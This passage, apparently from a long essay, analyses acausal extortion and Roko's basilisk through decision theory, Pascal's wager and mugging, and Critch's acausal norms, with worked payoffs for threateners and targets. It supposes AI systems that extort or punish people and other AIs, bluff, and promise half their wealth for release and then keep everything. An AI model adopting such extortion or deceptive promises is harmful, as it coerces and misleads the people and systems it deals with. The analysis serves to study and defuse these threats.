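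A threatener that controls a star could easily pass this test. If a donor would bring the threatener's creation forward by one second, saving it a second of the star's output, then G is about eight billion times C on the energy figures above. Carrying out the threat would be worthwhile if it won over just one more target in eight billion than a bluff would. Advanced AIs that control whole civilisations have even more to hand over, so the energy needed for punishment gives them little protection either.

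Most people, however, have no such influence on when a superintelligence arrives. If a donor had only one chance in ten billion of bringing it forward by a second, the expected gain would be slightly less than the resources needed for one punishment. With 1% compliance, carrying out the threat would then not be worthwhile, however much insight either side had. A threatener in another universe would have even worse prospects, because it has to search for its targets and may not know whether anything they do would help it.

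And if targets can't tell a real policy from a bluff, even a tenth of a nanosecond of starlight is too much to pay.

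## Whether a threatener would carry out its threat

A threatener needs a reason to carry out a punishment, even one that costs little. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and changes nothing, so if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she won't press it. LessWrong users raised this objection against Roko in 2010.

A CDT agent may still punish when someone else is watching. Suppose a second Bob can see what happens to the first, and pressing the button would make him 60 percentage points more likely to pay. Pressing then brings in $600 on average and costs $500, so Alice presses. But the punishment influences the second Bob through ordinary causation, because he has to learn of it before he decides. The people in Roko's scenario decide before any punishment happens, and agents in another universe never learn of it.

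### Judging the policy instead of the act

An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance instead compares the average payoff of each policy. Suppose 90% of Bobs would pay if Alice really meant to press the button, and 50% would pay if she were bluffing. A policy of pressing after every refusal is then worth $850 per Bob on average ($900 in payments, less $50 for pressing), while a policy of never pressing is worth $500. Alice gets the extra $350 only if she really would give up $500 to press the button whenever a Bob refuses. If she would back down, she is bluffing, and a Bob who understood her well enough would know it.

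An agent that follows a logical decision theory may punish a refusal that it can no longer prevent, as Yudkowsky grants. An agent that follows causal decision theory may also do so if it bound itself before its targets decided, for instance by building a device that carries out the threat automatically.

A threatener that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) may have no reason to carry out its threat once it knows the target has refused. In the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is good at reading people will rescue a man from the desert only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* points out that an EDT agent already in town doesn't pay, because paying is no longer evidence that it will survive. Similarly, when an EDT threatener already knows that a target has refused, punishing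 that target is not evidence that it complied. The threatener could have a reason to punish only if doing so were evidence that other targets, whose choices it didn't yet know, would comply.

So the objection from wasted resources works against only some agents. But an agent that can follow through on a threat still needs a reason to adopt a policy of doing so. One commenter on *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* suggested settling the matter by writing, at least in outline, a program that reasons its way into believing that a distant agent is extorting it, and then checking each step. The post contains no such program.

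### Why a threatener would rather bluff

Alice gained $350 only because a real policy persuaded more Bobs than a bluff did. Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that a real policy may not be more persuasive. A threatener does best if the target believes the threat but the threatener remains free not to carry it out after a refusal. Promises have the same problem: an AI that offers half of its future wealth in return for its freedom ends up with twice as much if people release it and it then keeps everything.

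People cooperate with a threatener because they expect punishment. If they would expect it just as much from a bluffer, carrying out the threat doesn't make them more likely to cooperate. This answers a worried LessWrong reader who asked why the AI couldn't reason that real punishment slightly raises the chance of cooperation, and so is worth the resources.

Targets may differ in what they can find out. Let v be the share who can check the threatener's policy and will comply only if it is real, and let g be the share who comply with anything that looks like a threat. Everyone else refuses. Then p₁ is v + g and p₀ is g. Leaving aside the cost of modelling, execution pays only if

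vG > (1 − v − g)C.

If a fifth of Bobs are credulous, Alice should carry out her threats only if more than about 27% of Bobs can check her policy. For a threatener with 1,000 times as much to gain as to lose, the threshold is only about 0.08%. But if no Bobs can check (v is zero), punishment is a waste however much the threatener stands to gain, because credulous targets bring it the same income whether or not it punishes.

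A threatener that can tell these groups apart does better still to punish only the refusers who could check its policy, and to bluff everyone else. It loses no compliance, and it seldom has to punish anyone because the targets who can check mostly comply. So even if a real threat against some well-informed AI were worthwhile, the threatener would have no reason to punish ill-informed humans.

Roko expected that thinking through his argument would make people more likely targets, but doing so falls far short of checking what a particular AI will do. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the AI might deal with whole classes of similar minds instead of individuals, but v is still zero for a class in which nobody can check.

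Targets may eventually work out that the threatener does best by bluffing, and stop complying. Actually punishing them could make the threat effective again only if targets could detect the change. If they can't, everyone will ignore the threat and the threatener will have no reason to carry it out.

### The figure attributed to Nate Soares

A threatener with a vast amount at stake could act on a very small difference between p₁ and p₀. The Sun will give off roughly 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, while one punishment would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ joules on the earlier figures. If one person's compliance decided whether an AI would ever own a star, a real policy of punishment would be worthwhile even if it raised the probability of compliance by only about one part in 10²⁷.

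This is presumably why someone mentioned a probability as small as one in 10²⁴ to Soares. According to a LessWrong user who recounted the exchange while answering a question about whether acausal extortion works, Soares replied that a superintelligence could push the probability even lower. It is not quite clear from the user's wording whether this is the probability that the AI would punish someone or that the person would give it a reason to.

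On either reading, the answer is more reasonable than it looks from the number. The AI only needs to know whether any step in the person's reasoning would have come out differently if the AI's policy had been different. It does not need to forecast human behaviour to 24 decimal places, which nobody could do. If no step would have come out differently, p₁ and p₀ are equal, and the AI can choose not to punish.

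The argument that an AI would not carry out its threat is weakest where it assumes the AI is confident in its own decision theory. Suppose a star depended on one person's compliance, and the AI gave even a one-in-a-billion chance to some theory on which punishing her had made her comply. The expected gain from punishing her would then far outweigh the energy needed to do it. Soares may be right that a superintelligence would have no such doubt, but people who have not yet finished the theory can't be sure. This objection does little damage to the sceptical case, though, because hardly anyone's compliance would affect so much.

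### Agents that start with CDT and rewrite themselves

An agent that starts with CDT may not keep it. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both the closed box and the one holding $1,000, so an accurate predictor leaves the closed box empty. But if the predictor has not examined the agent yet, the agent can rewrite itself to take only the closed box, which causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it.

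Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes the agent that results when a CDT agent rewrites its own code. The rewritten agent takes only the closed box if the predictor examined the new code, but takes both boxes if the predictor examined the old agent and worked out in advance what it would become. This difference seems perverse, since the predictor may be equally accurate in both cases. It arises because a prediction based on the old agent has already been made when the CDT agent writes the new code. The CDT agent therefore regards the contents of the closed box as fixed, and a successor that takes both boxes will collect $1,000 more.

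Some LessWrong users have argued that a CDT agent would instead adopt a logical decision theory outright, because its successor would then win the $1,000,000 in the old cases too. But a CDT agent does not believe it can still affect those cases, so they give it no reason to make that choice.

Tailcalled argues on the same grounds that such an AI would not punish people for choices they made before it existed. A successor that punished them would use up resources and, as far as the CDT agent can see, bring about no benefit.

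The agent would also have no reason to write a successor that threatens anyone in another universe, because the rewriting has no physical effects there. The only remaining targets are agents that it can physically affect and that choose after the rewriting, such as another AI that reads the new code before deciding whether to give in. The rewritten agent could threaten that AI and intend to carry out the threat.

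According to Arbital, any agents that the rewritten agent builds will keep the same cut-off date. Later upgrades would therefore give them no reason to punish people for what they did before the first rewriting, which would protect people from Roko's AI. A commenter on *Can you control the past* considers the fixed cut-off date a serious defect and concludes that a CDT agent can never fully repair itself.

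*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes this. It argues that an AI could see itself as one of many similar AIs across many universes. A policy of punishing might increase the number of universes in which such AIs come to exist, which would make the policy useful to them as a group. But a CDT agent ignores the kind of influence this benefit depends on, so the argument would not persuade it.

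A better reply is that the AI may never have followed CDT. If it already follows a logical decision theory by the time it becomes powerful, it has no cut-off date. Training or its own reflection might lead it to follow such a theory, though merely learning about one would not.

A CDT agent may also behave differently if it suspects that it is inside somebody else's simulation. Suppose Alice thinks she may be a simulation that Bob is running, and that he will pay the real Alice only if the simulation presses the button. If she is the simulation, pressing earns the real Alice $1,000. If she is not, it costs her $500, so pressing is the better choice if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above one in three. A future AI would not wonder whether it exists only in a human's mind, because a human's idea of it is far too crude, but two AIs that model each other in detail might have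 good reason to wonder whether they are simulations.

### Whether training will produce CDT agents

The Manifund proposal's warning that training may push AIs towards CDT has some support. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, argues that AIs which seek reward within each training episode are likely to follow CDT. Training would weaken any tendency of such an AI to give up reward in one episode because doing so is evidence that it will do well in others, since only the reward from an episode reinforces the AI's behaviour in that episode.

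A commenter on the Kimi experiment worked through Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that a model takes only the closed box, and let x be 1 if it does so on a given try and 0 if it takes both boxes. The reward is 10p − x, because the predictor responds to the model's general tendency, and the model loses one point each time it leaves the second box. At p = 0.9, the model scores 8 for taking one box and 9 for taking both. Training compares tries made with the same p, so it always favours taking both, even as the average reward falls from 9 to 0.

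The calculation also applies to a simple threat. Let p be the probability that a model punishes refusers, and suppose targets can detect this tendency and comply more often when it is high. The model loses one point each time it punishes. Tries in which it lets a refuser off will score higher than tries in which it punishes, so training will teach it not to punish, even though targets then comply less and less. Nobody in the discussion tested this version, but it suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce models that are reluctant to carry out their threats.

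Commenters trace the general effect to *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, which studies how learning algorithms behave in problems of this type. The effect is not inevitable. A reader of the Redwood Research post points out that if training gave two copies the same random draws, so that they always acted alike, it would no longer push them towards CDT. Participants in the Kimi discussion suggest that methods that compare whole variants of a model, rather than single attempts by one model, could teach it to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Such methods could presumably also teach a model to carry out threats.

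Today's strongest models also show little sign of being pushed towards causal decision theory (CDT), and tend to say they favour functional decision theory. A researcher who worked on DTBench, a decision-theory benchmark, took this as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much of the training that would push models towards CDT. Sceptics therefore can't assume that advanced AIs will follow CDT.

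It is also unclear whether we should hope that AIs follow causal decision theory (CDT). One commenter called the tendency towards CDT one of the few effects of reinforcement learning that make people safer by default. The Manifund proposal warns instead that CDT agents would be easy to exploit. Both could be right. If every powerful AI followed CDT, there would be many exploitable targets but hardly any acausal threateners. A mixed population would be more dangerous, with a few AIs willing to carry out threats and most of the others giving in to any threat that was credible and within causal reach. Training most but not all AIs towards CDT could produce this mixture.

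### Targets that can check

The bluffing argument is much weaker when a target can inspect the threatener, even imperfectly. Suppose that only one threatener in 20 is sincere, and that every sincere threatener passes inspection but so does one bluffer in ten. Out of 200 threateners, all 10 sincere ones pass, along with 19 of the 190 bluffers. About a third of the threats that pass are therefore real, which is well above the one in ten or so at which Bob would give in.

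Alice now has a good reason to be sincere. If Bob pays whenever her policy passes the inspection, a real policy earns her $1,000 and a bluff earns her $100 on average. A target still has little reason to put effort into inspecting a threatener. The threatener could reduce the effort needed by making its code easy to read, but a bluffer would have just as much reason to display code that only looked sincere.

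As well as showing what a program would do if run, an inspection has to show the target that the program will still be in control when the time comes to punish, and that it will have the means to do so. An AI that can rewrite itself would have to prove that it won't.

AIs in separate universes can't inspect each other. They could use the formal proofs that Critch recommends in his essay *Acausal normalcy*, but a proof has to be about a particular program. A target could prove that a threatener of a certain design would punish refusers and still be unsure whether any such threatener exists.

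### Commitments made for other purposes

An agent might carry out a threat even when doing so brings no extra compliance, because it follows a rule that benefits it elsewhere. Suppose Alice always does what she says she will do, and this reputation brings her $5,000 worth of business. If she has told Bob that she will press the button, it is worth spending $500 to keep her word, even though a bluff would have frightened Bob just as much.

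This is a real worry for AIs that talk to each other. It matters less for acausal extortion, because a threatener that has never said anything has made no promise it must keep. Roko's AI would need a much odder rule, such as punishing everyone who failed to help it before it existed. If it wanted to show living rivals that it punishes opponents, punishing a living opponent would show that more clearly. An agent that chooses its rules carefully could choose ones that don't apply to the dead or the distant past. Agents may choose carelessly if each gains by committing first, but this is mainly a danger between AIs.

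People could also build the rule into an AI deliberately, hoping to frighten others into helping with the project. One LessWrong commenter objected that the builders would have to agree to build this menacing kind of AI and no other, which seems harder than agreeing not to build it. The plan would also frighten people only if the builders told them about it, which would make it an ordinary threat by the builders.

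### Agents that value the harm itself

The analysis so far assumes that the threatener would prefer not to carry out the punishment. An agent with cruel or vengeful values might want to carry it out. For such an agent, C is negative, so it has no reason to bluff and needs no special decision theory to follow through.

An AI that would harm people whatever they did is not extorting them, because extortion aims to gain compliance and here compliance changes nothing. A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* makes this distinction, noting that in some possible futures AIs cause great suffering simply because they are powerful and hostile, without any acausal interaction. That possibility is a reason to avoid building hostile AIs, but not a reason to obey one in advance.

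An agent might also enjoy doing harm but be willing to stop for a price. Suppose Bob's ruin is worth $700 to Alice and pressing the button costs her $500. She gains $200 by pressing it, so she will do so unless someone gives her a reason not to. She would do better to accept $1,000 from Bob and leave him alone. Since she would have ruined him anyway, the payment leaves both of them better off than if each had pursued their own interests. This makes it closer to an unpleasant trade than to extortion.

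Even after Bob pays Alice the $1,000, pressing the button is still worth $200 to her. If she follows CDT and nobody will hold her to the bargain, she will press it anyway. Bob therefore has a reason to pay only if he can predict that she will hold back once paid, and without contact that is no easier than predicting that she would carry out the threat.

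## Whether rival threats cancel out

Suppose a target is convinced that one AI would punish her for refusing. She still has to consider whether another might punish her for complying. LessWrong users often raise this objection to Roko's scenario. Two possible AIs might be hostile to each other and each seek to be created, and the second might punish anyone who had helped the first. If the two dangers are equally great, fear of punishment gives her no reason to help or to refuse. Both this argument and some of the objections to it are much older than AI.

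### From many gods to many muggers

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should try to believe in God even without good evidence. He reasoned that a believer gives up only something finite, while salvation is infinitely valuable, so any chance that God exists, however small, makes belief the better bet. The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way.

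Diderot's reply alone does not help the unbeliever. Duncan (2018) points out in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that if one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, both kinds of believer have a chance of an infinite reward and the unbeliever has none. The objection needs a possible god who saves only unbelievers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention an even closer parallel to the counter-threat, Martin's (1983) "perverse master", a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't.

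If a god who favours sceptics has any chance of existing, every option has infinite expected value, and some critics think this refutes Pascal. Duncan thinks the argument proves too much. If an urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and the prize is infinite, a ticket that wins on black has the same expected value as a ticket that wins on white, yet nobody would choose white. He therefore replaces the infinite reward with an enormous finite one, H. Belief is then the better bet only if a god who favours believers is more probable than a god who favours sceptics by more than f/H, where f is roughly the worldly cost of believing. Because H is so large, almost any difference in probability determines which bet is better. Duncan argues that nobody has good grounds for thinking that the difference favours belief.

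Pascal's mugging has finite stakes from the start. Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* and illustrated it with a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens an unimaginably large number of simulated people. He accepted rival gods as an answer to Pascal's original wager, since it is easy to argue that infinities cancel. But he warned that with finite stakes, unless the opposing outcomes cancelled exactly, the smallest difference between their probabilities would dictate the choice of an AI that calculated strictly, and he had no solution. In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal trades a wallet worth one happy day for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, an expected profit of 99 days.

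Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give the dialogue a different ending. A stranger points out that there may be other muggers in the alley, and that one of them might give Pascal the same reward for turning the first one down. Pascal sees no reason to think this any less likely than the first mugger keeping his word, so he can leave both possibilities out of his calculation. Hiller and Hasan would ignore a remote possibility only if an equally weighty one offset it, so they do not dismiss small risks in general. A single car journey, for example, is more likely to make the climate slightly worse than slightly better, so that risk still counts.

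An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post had made a similar point. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause vast suffering in some world outside ours, but nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it might do so just as easily. Someone replied that the mugger's case is different because he has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. In acausal extortion nobody has said what they will do, so anyone who thinks one threat outweighs its rivals needs some other reason.

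### How exact the balance has to be

Call the first AI A and its rival B. A punishes people who don't help it, and B punishes people who help A. In the target's inequality, (2a − 1)·e measured how much complying reduces the chance of punishment. Let d be this quantity for A. For B, let r be the corresponding quantity, which is how much helping A increases the chance that B will punish her. If both punishments do harm h, helping A pays only if

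(d − r)·h > k.

This has the same form as Duncan's condition. Suppose complying means a loss of k, and each punishment is 1,000,000 times as bad as that loss. She then does better to help if d exceeds r by more than one in a million. If r exceeds d by more than that, she does better to give up k to avoid helping. The threats cancel only while her two estimates differ by less than one in a million.

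The weak threatener from the earlier example judged correctly 51% of the time and punished 1% of those it took for refusers. If A is that threatener, d is 0.0002, and helping A reduces the target's expected punishment by 200k. If B is just as good a judge and punishes 1% of those it takes for helpers, helping A also adds 200k in expected punishment from B, so she would be giving up k for nothing. But if B punishes only 0.9% of them, helping A adds only 180k, and she comes out 19k ahead even after giving up k. So a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in B's punishment rate would be enough to make her obey A. With larger punishments, an even smaller difference would be enough.

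B's threat also has to punish A's helpers and spare bystanders if it is to give the target a reason to help neither AI. Suppose instead that B wants to exist too, and punishes everyone who doesn't help B. A target who does nothing is then in danger from both AIs. Helping A removes one danger without changing the other, so B's threat doesn't offset A's, and the two AIs are competing for the target's help.

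### Does ignorance make the threats equal?

Nobody can estimate such quantities to within one in a million, but Hiller and Hasan don't require it. They allow that some of the remote possibilities may be more likely than others, and claim only that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to give one side more weight. A target who thinks A and B are equally likely to be the greater danger, and by similar margins, can put the expected difference at zero even though the true difference is probably not zero.

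Someone who can't tell which rival threat is more likely may not be justified in treating them as equally likely. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, warns against a similar mistake when people guess how other civilisations would answer a moral question, which is to treat being unable to say which answer would win as evidence of an exact tie. The result of assigning equal weights also depends on how one divides the possibilities. One LessWrong commenter divided possible realities into those with a god who rewards people regardless of how they wager, those with a god who punishes them regardless, and those with no god. The commenter gave each group the same weight and put the chance of a good or neutral outcome at two thirds. Someone who split the punishing gods into two kinds and weighted all four groups equally would put it at one half.

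The target can instead decline to estimate the difference between d and r. Duncan concludes that the wager suffers from "a fatal indeterminacy", which is a different claim from saying that the gods cancel out. The distinction matters when new evidence arrives. If the target holds that d and r are exactly equal, evidence that shifts the difference by two in a million in favour of complying is enough to make her comply. If she will say only that the difference lies between minus 1% and plus 1%, the same evidence shifts both ends of the range by two in a million, and she still can't say which threat is stronger.

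A cautious person might then compare the worst cases. If A and B could be equally dangerous for all she knows, the worst outcome of helping is as bad as the worst outcome of refusing, except that she has also given up k. Refusing is therefore the better choice even for someone extremely cautious.

Declining to estimate the odds seems the better position for a human, and it doesn't require every threat to have an equal opposite. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue objects that declining looks like an excuse, because Pascal is happy to give odds on other things. This objection would be strong if the target had something to base the odds on. People give odds on tomorrow's weather because they have seen a lot of weather, but no one has any record of how superintelligences treat those who helped their rivals.

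### Some demands are easier to guess than others

A LessWrong user who had asked for a decisive argument against acausal extortion accepted rival possibilities as an answer to Pascal's mugger but not to Roko. The user thought that a future superintelligence was likely to exist and would probably want to exist, since it couldn't pursue its aims otherwise. An AI that punished people for helping it would be much harder to explain. The user added that the fame of Roko's post might have made the simplest version of the threat a Schelling point, an option that agents converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. The newcomer who worried about an alien similarly argued that aliens with very different final aims would want many of the same things as means to those aims, so their demands would not be random.

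This defeats the least careful version of cancellation, which assumes a perverse master for every threatener just because someone can imagine one. But A's rivals don't have to be perverse, because any agent that stands to lose if A exists has an ordinary motive to deter A's helpers. One LessWrong user expects so many possible AIs to compete for influence over humans that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any of them, especially since each would want to punish those who gave in to the others.

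People also can't work out what to do from an AI's wish to exist, because every possible AI has that wish and each would need them to act differently. Suppose ten systems each have a 10% chance of becoming the first superintelligence. A programmer who joins one of the companies building them might raise one system's chance to 10.9% and lower the other nine to 9.9% each, which helps one possible AI and slightly harms nine. She probably can't tell which one she has helped, because the system that finally succeeds may have little connection to the project she joined.

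A defender of the threat could answer that some acts might serve every possible superintelligence, because they make it more likely that one of some kind will exist. But a system that people trained a year earlier, on other data and with other methods, might have quite different aims. An AI that would be built only if research went more slowly is not helped by people who speed it up. Roko's original AI partly escapes this problem, since it wants humanity to do well and need not care which system brings that about. But people who share that aim disagree sharply over whether faster AI research serves it or endangers it.

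A recognisable motive may raise the target's estimate of e, the chance that A punishes refusers, but it does not raise (2a − 1) in her inequality, which stays at zero if her guess about what A would count as help is no better than a coin toss.

Ignorance protects humans here, but advanced AIs might know much more and so lack that protection. A threatener could want something definite from another civilisation's AI, such as a share of its resources spent on a particular project. LessWrong's account of acausal trade describes agents that estimate how probable each possible partner is and divide their efforts accordingly. An AI able to do that for partners might also be able to do it for threateners, and find that some threats outweigh their rivals.

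### Punished whichever way one chooses?

The newcomer found no comfort in cancellation. If one alien wants him to order chocolate ice cream and another wants vanilla, one of them will punish him whichever he orders. On this view, rival threats that cancel out give him no guidance about what to do, but he still suffers the harm. This was why he worried about having understood the mechanism at all.

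The threatener's inequality gives a way to test this. Suppose that nobody would help A of their own accord, and that B's counter-threat is strong enough to keep everyone from helping even if A's threat is real. Then p₁ and p₀, the chances of compliance with a real threat and with a bluff, are both zero. Execution costs A the full C for every target and gains it nothing, so A does better to punish nobody. B has nobody to punish either, because no one has helped A. A person who understands the mechanism but whom A cannot steer is worth no more to A than a person who has never heard of it. (An AI that values the harm itself might still act, but it would have no reason to single out people who know about acausal extortion.)

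Where rival threats really cancel, they neither guide the target's choice nor lead to harm. But they might cancel on average without cancelling for each target. Suppose A threatens to punish AIs that don't help it, B threatens to punish those that do, and 1,000 AIs can partly read both threateners. Half find A slightly more credible and help it, while the other half find B more credible and refuse. A's policy has won it 500 helpers, which may be well worth the resources needed to punish the 500 refusers. B's policy has stopped 500 AIs from helping A, which may be worth the resources needed to punish the other 500. If so, both threateners have reason to carry out their threats, and all 1,000 AIs suffer.

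A and B would avoid this if they could identify the targets they couldn't sway and leave them alone. The example also doesn't apply to humans who can't tell a real threat from a bluff. But what the newcomer fears could happen among AIs with imperfect insight into one another.

### Norms instead of counter-threats

Critch expects extortion to be rare whether or not rival threats cancel out. He thinks it is a mistake to picture a civilisation bargaining with one distant partner at a time. It would do better to ask what the others in general value or tolerate, because acting on the answer would earn it the goodwill of many at once. Civilisations could also refuse certain kinds of deal, as countries do when they impose an embargo. If most of them conclude that extortion is unacceptable, using short arguments rather than simulations that need a lot of computation, a threatener has to take all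 of them into account. The target's safety then no longer depends on a rival threat matching each threat to within one in a million.

Critch puts boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders, near the centre of acausal norms. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Very different minds could notice such boundaries and expect others to notice them too, which would make norms about them natural Schelling points.

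His 2026 essay develops the idea with a familiar puzzle. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow but haven't settled where or when. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. He also expects them to be more confident in that choice if all of Paris has lost phone and internet service than if one person has lost a bag with a phone in it, because in the outage each knows that the other is also guessing. The most obvious answer becomes safer still if ten strangers are trying to join them. People who would not have risked a long walk on an uncertain guess may now set out, which makes the guess safer for everyone else.

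Critch then replaces the meeting place with a moral question. Beings from every kind of successful civilisation have to say whether some behaviour is good or bad. They cannot confer, but they know that they are all trying to give the most common answer. If that answer would be "good", he calls the behaviour Schelling-good.

Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument that stealing is bad is short. Almost any civilisation needs its members to be able to plan, and they can't if they must guard everything from everyone. An argument that stealing is good needs special circumstances or a different definition of stealing. Anyone can notice this imbalance and expect others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the answer to give. Critch applies the same reasoning to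 groups and then to civilisations. He is "pretty sure" that threatening another civilisation to take its resources, which is effectively extortion, is Schelling-bad.

But the conclusion is about what these beings would answer, and Critch acknowledges that they might behave quite differently. He imagines a norm that about 1% of beings follow and nearly everyone else ignores, and thinks it could still be the Schelling answer if no one held the opposite norm. In the comments he recalls communities where people would confidently have named "premarital sex is bad" as the expected answer, although most of them had premarital sex. He also thinks civilisations probably do invade one another.

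A threatener could therefore agree that extortion is bad and still extort. The norm changes the threatener's calculation only if targets refuse because of it, which lowers p₁, or if other agents treat extorters worse, which raises C. Critch gives selfish reasons for following such norms, including a wider choice of partners and fewer enemies. Those reasons are strongest between agents that may one day meet. They apply to an agent that can never meet its victims only if it expects others to infer its conduct from afar and treat it worse as a result.

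### Doubts about the norms

One commenter on Critch's essay asked about stealing from civilisations with which one has no causal connection, and saw no argument in the essay for calling this "bad" rather than "good". The argument about stealing relies on civilisations that trade and keep the peace growing larger than those that don't, and this has no obvious counterpart between universes. Critch replied that a better understanding of causation would eventually remove the distinction between causal and acausal dealings. The commenter then asked whether anything selects for civilisations that think this way. This seems to be the weakest point in the case, because the norm against stealing would have to hold for extortion between universes.

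His earlier account also drew doubts. One LessWrong user wrote that its arguments had not persuaded them at all that acausal dealings would turn out normal. A more sympathetic reviewer found it plausible that boundaries would matter, but saw little compelling mathematics behind the idea. The reviewer added that the norms might depend on facts about the wider universe that humans don't know, such as whether most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals. Even in the Paris puzzle, the obvious meeting place depends on who is guessing. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

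The identity of the participants also matters. If civilisations like ours usually lose control of the AIs they build, as one commenter on the earlier account suggested, then most of the agents settling the norms may be misaligned AIs. Wei Dai, a LessWrong user who devised an early version of updateless decision theory, raised a related doubt about Schelling goodness. People who use AI agents for programming constantly shut them down and reclaim their resources. Wei Dai imagines a civilisation of countless agents serving one superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might never consider it a moral question. Critch answered that if a supervisor constantly intervenes in an agent's work, the meaningful boundary surrounds the whole system. That answer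 addresses conduct within such a civilisation, but not how it treats its neighbours.

Threateners might also cooperate with each other. A defender of Roko's scenario argues that AIs able to compete acausally should also be able to make acausal agreements, and would gain more from agreeing than from competing. In the earlier example, B might stop punishing A's helpers in return for a similar favour. The target would then face A's threat alone, and giving up k would save her 200k in expected punishment. Such a pact adds little to the danger for humans, because it would not help them tell a real threat from a bluff, but it would remove much of the protection that AIs get from having many threateners. One LessWrong user expects the strongest alliances to be those that oppose extortion, because "work together to prevent it" is a simpler rule than any particular threatener's demand. The defender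 largely accepts this, but worries that humans may be building the only superintelligence in reach, in which case what most civilisations do elsewhere would help little.

The norms might protect advanced agents from one another but not protect humans. In the comments on Critch's essay, a participant proposed "good" as the Schelling answer to whether it is good or bad for the powerful to exploit beings with no power. Critch disagreed, though he was less confident than he was about stealing. He thinks most civilisations would want a norm of mercy as insurance, because any of them could become powerless one day. The participant replied that no powerful civilisation had turned up to make people on Earth treat the sentient beings in their power better. Another participant thought it obvious why agents of similar power would respect each other's boundaries, but wanted a better reason for them to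 extend the same respect to grass.

Humans could end up in the position of the grass, or of the animals they farm. The reviewer who mentioned spirals suggested that humans may already have marked themselves, by how they treat animals, as beings that others need not treat well. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, and he warns against relying on the norms to make AI safe.

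## How easy it is to refuse

A target can still refuse even if no rival threat or norm protects it. LessWrong users often dismiss acausal extortion for this reason alone. They argue that anyone can decide never to give in, and that a threatener that knows a target has decided this has nothing to gain from threatening it.

### What a known refuser does to the calculation

Counting the cost M of finding and modelling a target, execution pays the threatener only if

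(p₁ − p₀)G > (1 − p₁)C + M.

If a target gives in to neither real threats nor bluffs, p₁ and p₀ are both zero. The left side is then zero and the right side is C + M, so carrying out threats is a pure loss, however much the target owns. Bluffing gains nothing either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a target that gives in encourages others to extort it too, and suggests that this may be why so many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in.

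All this assumes that the threatener can recognise a refuser. Suppose some Bobs would pay if Alice's threat were real but not if it were a bluff, and the rest would never pay. If Alice can't tell them apart and threatens them all, she gains $1,000 from each payer and punishes every refuser, losing $500 on each. This is worthwhile unless more than two thirds are refusers. For a threatener with 1,000 times as much to gain as to lose, it is worthwhile unless more than 99.9% are refusers.

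Suppose Alice can usually tell in advance whether a Bob will pay, and threatens only those she thinks will. A refuser she mistakes for a payer loses $10,000, while a payer she correctly identifies loses $1,000. Refusing is then the better policy for a single Bob only if she judges correctly more than about 91% of the time. If the punishment were 5,000 times as bad as complying, she would have to be right more than 99.98% of the time. A Bob whose decision is linked to those of many similar Bobs has a stronger reason to refuse, because together they could raise the share of refusers enough to make threats unprofitable.

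An AI might be that easy to recognise if the threatener can read its code. Humans are harder to recognise, but refusing is also much simpler for them.

### Refusing by doing nothing

A threatener gains from a person only if she does something for it that she would not otherwise have done. Someone who reads about Roko's scenario, worries about it and then carries on as before has refused. She doesn't have to make a vow, find the flaw in the argument or feel certain, because none of these changes what the threatener gets from her.

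One LessWrong user made a similar point to a worried reader, writing that acausal extortion works only to the extent that people spend a lot of time thinking about who might want to extort them and then commit a lot of resources to helping. Few people do this, so the threats fail. The user conceded that they might still work on someone determined to comply. But such a person can't tell a real policy of punishment from a bluff, so a threatener would get the same help from her without punishing anyone.

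The reader had complained that there are objections to the advice to commit to refusing, and replies to those objections, and that it was unclear where the argument ends. Two AIs that model each other may have to follow that argument, but a person doesn't, because wherever she is in it, she is refusing as long as she doesn't act on the threat.

An AI that manages a civilisation's resources, by contrast, may well need a rule for handling threats. Threateners that can model the AI will take that rule into account, or will try to commit to their threats before they learn what it is.

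### The baron and the countess

At a workshop in 2010, Yudkowsky presented a model of blackmail in which the target pays. Stuart Armstrong, who attended, described it in *The Blackmail Equation*. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she gives him money. Each would lose 100 units if he revealed it, and the payment moves 10 units from her to him. The baron chooses his tactic assuming she will treat his choice as fixed. If he commits to revealing the affair unless she pays, she compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100 and pays.

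Because she pays, the baron never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter how badly the revelation would hurt him. In the threatener's inequality, p₁ is 1, so the term for the harm to him from punishing her drops out. If she were certain to refuse, the term for his gain would drop out instead.

If the baron must take the countess's refusal as given, the result is reversed. He loses nothing by staying silent and 100 by revealing the affair, so he stays silent. In Armstrong's account, they can't each take the other's policy as given.

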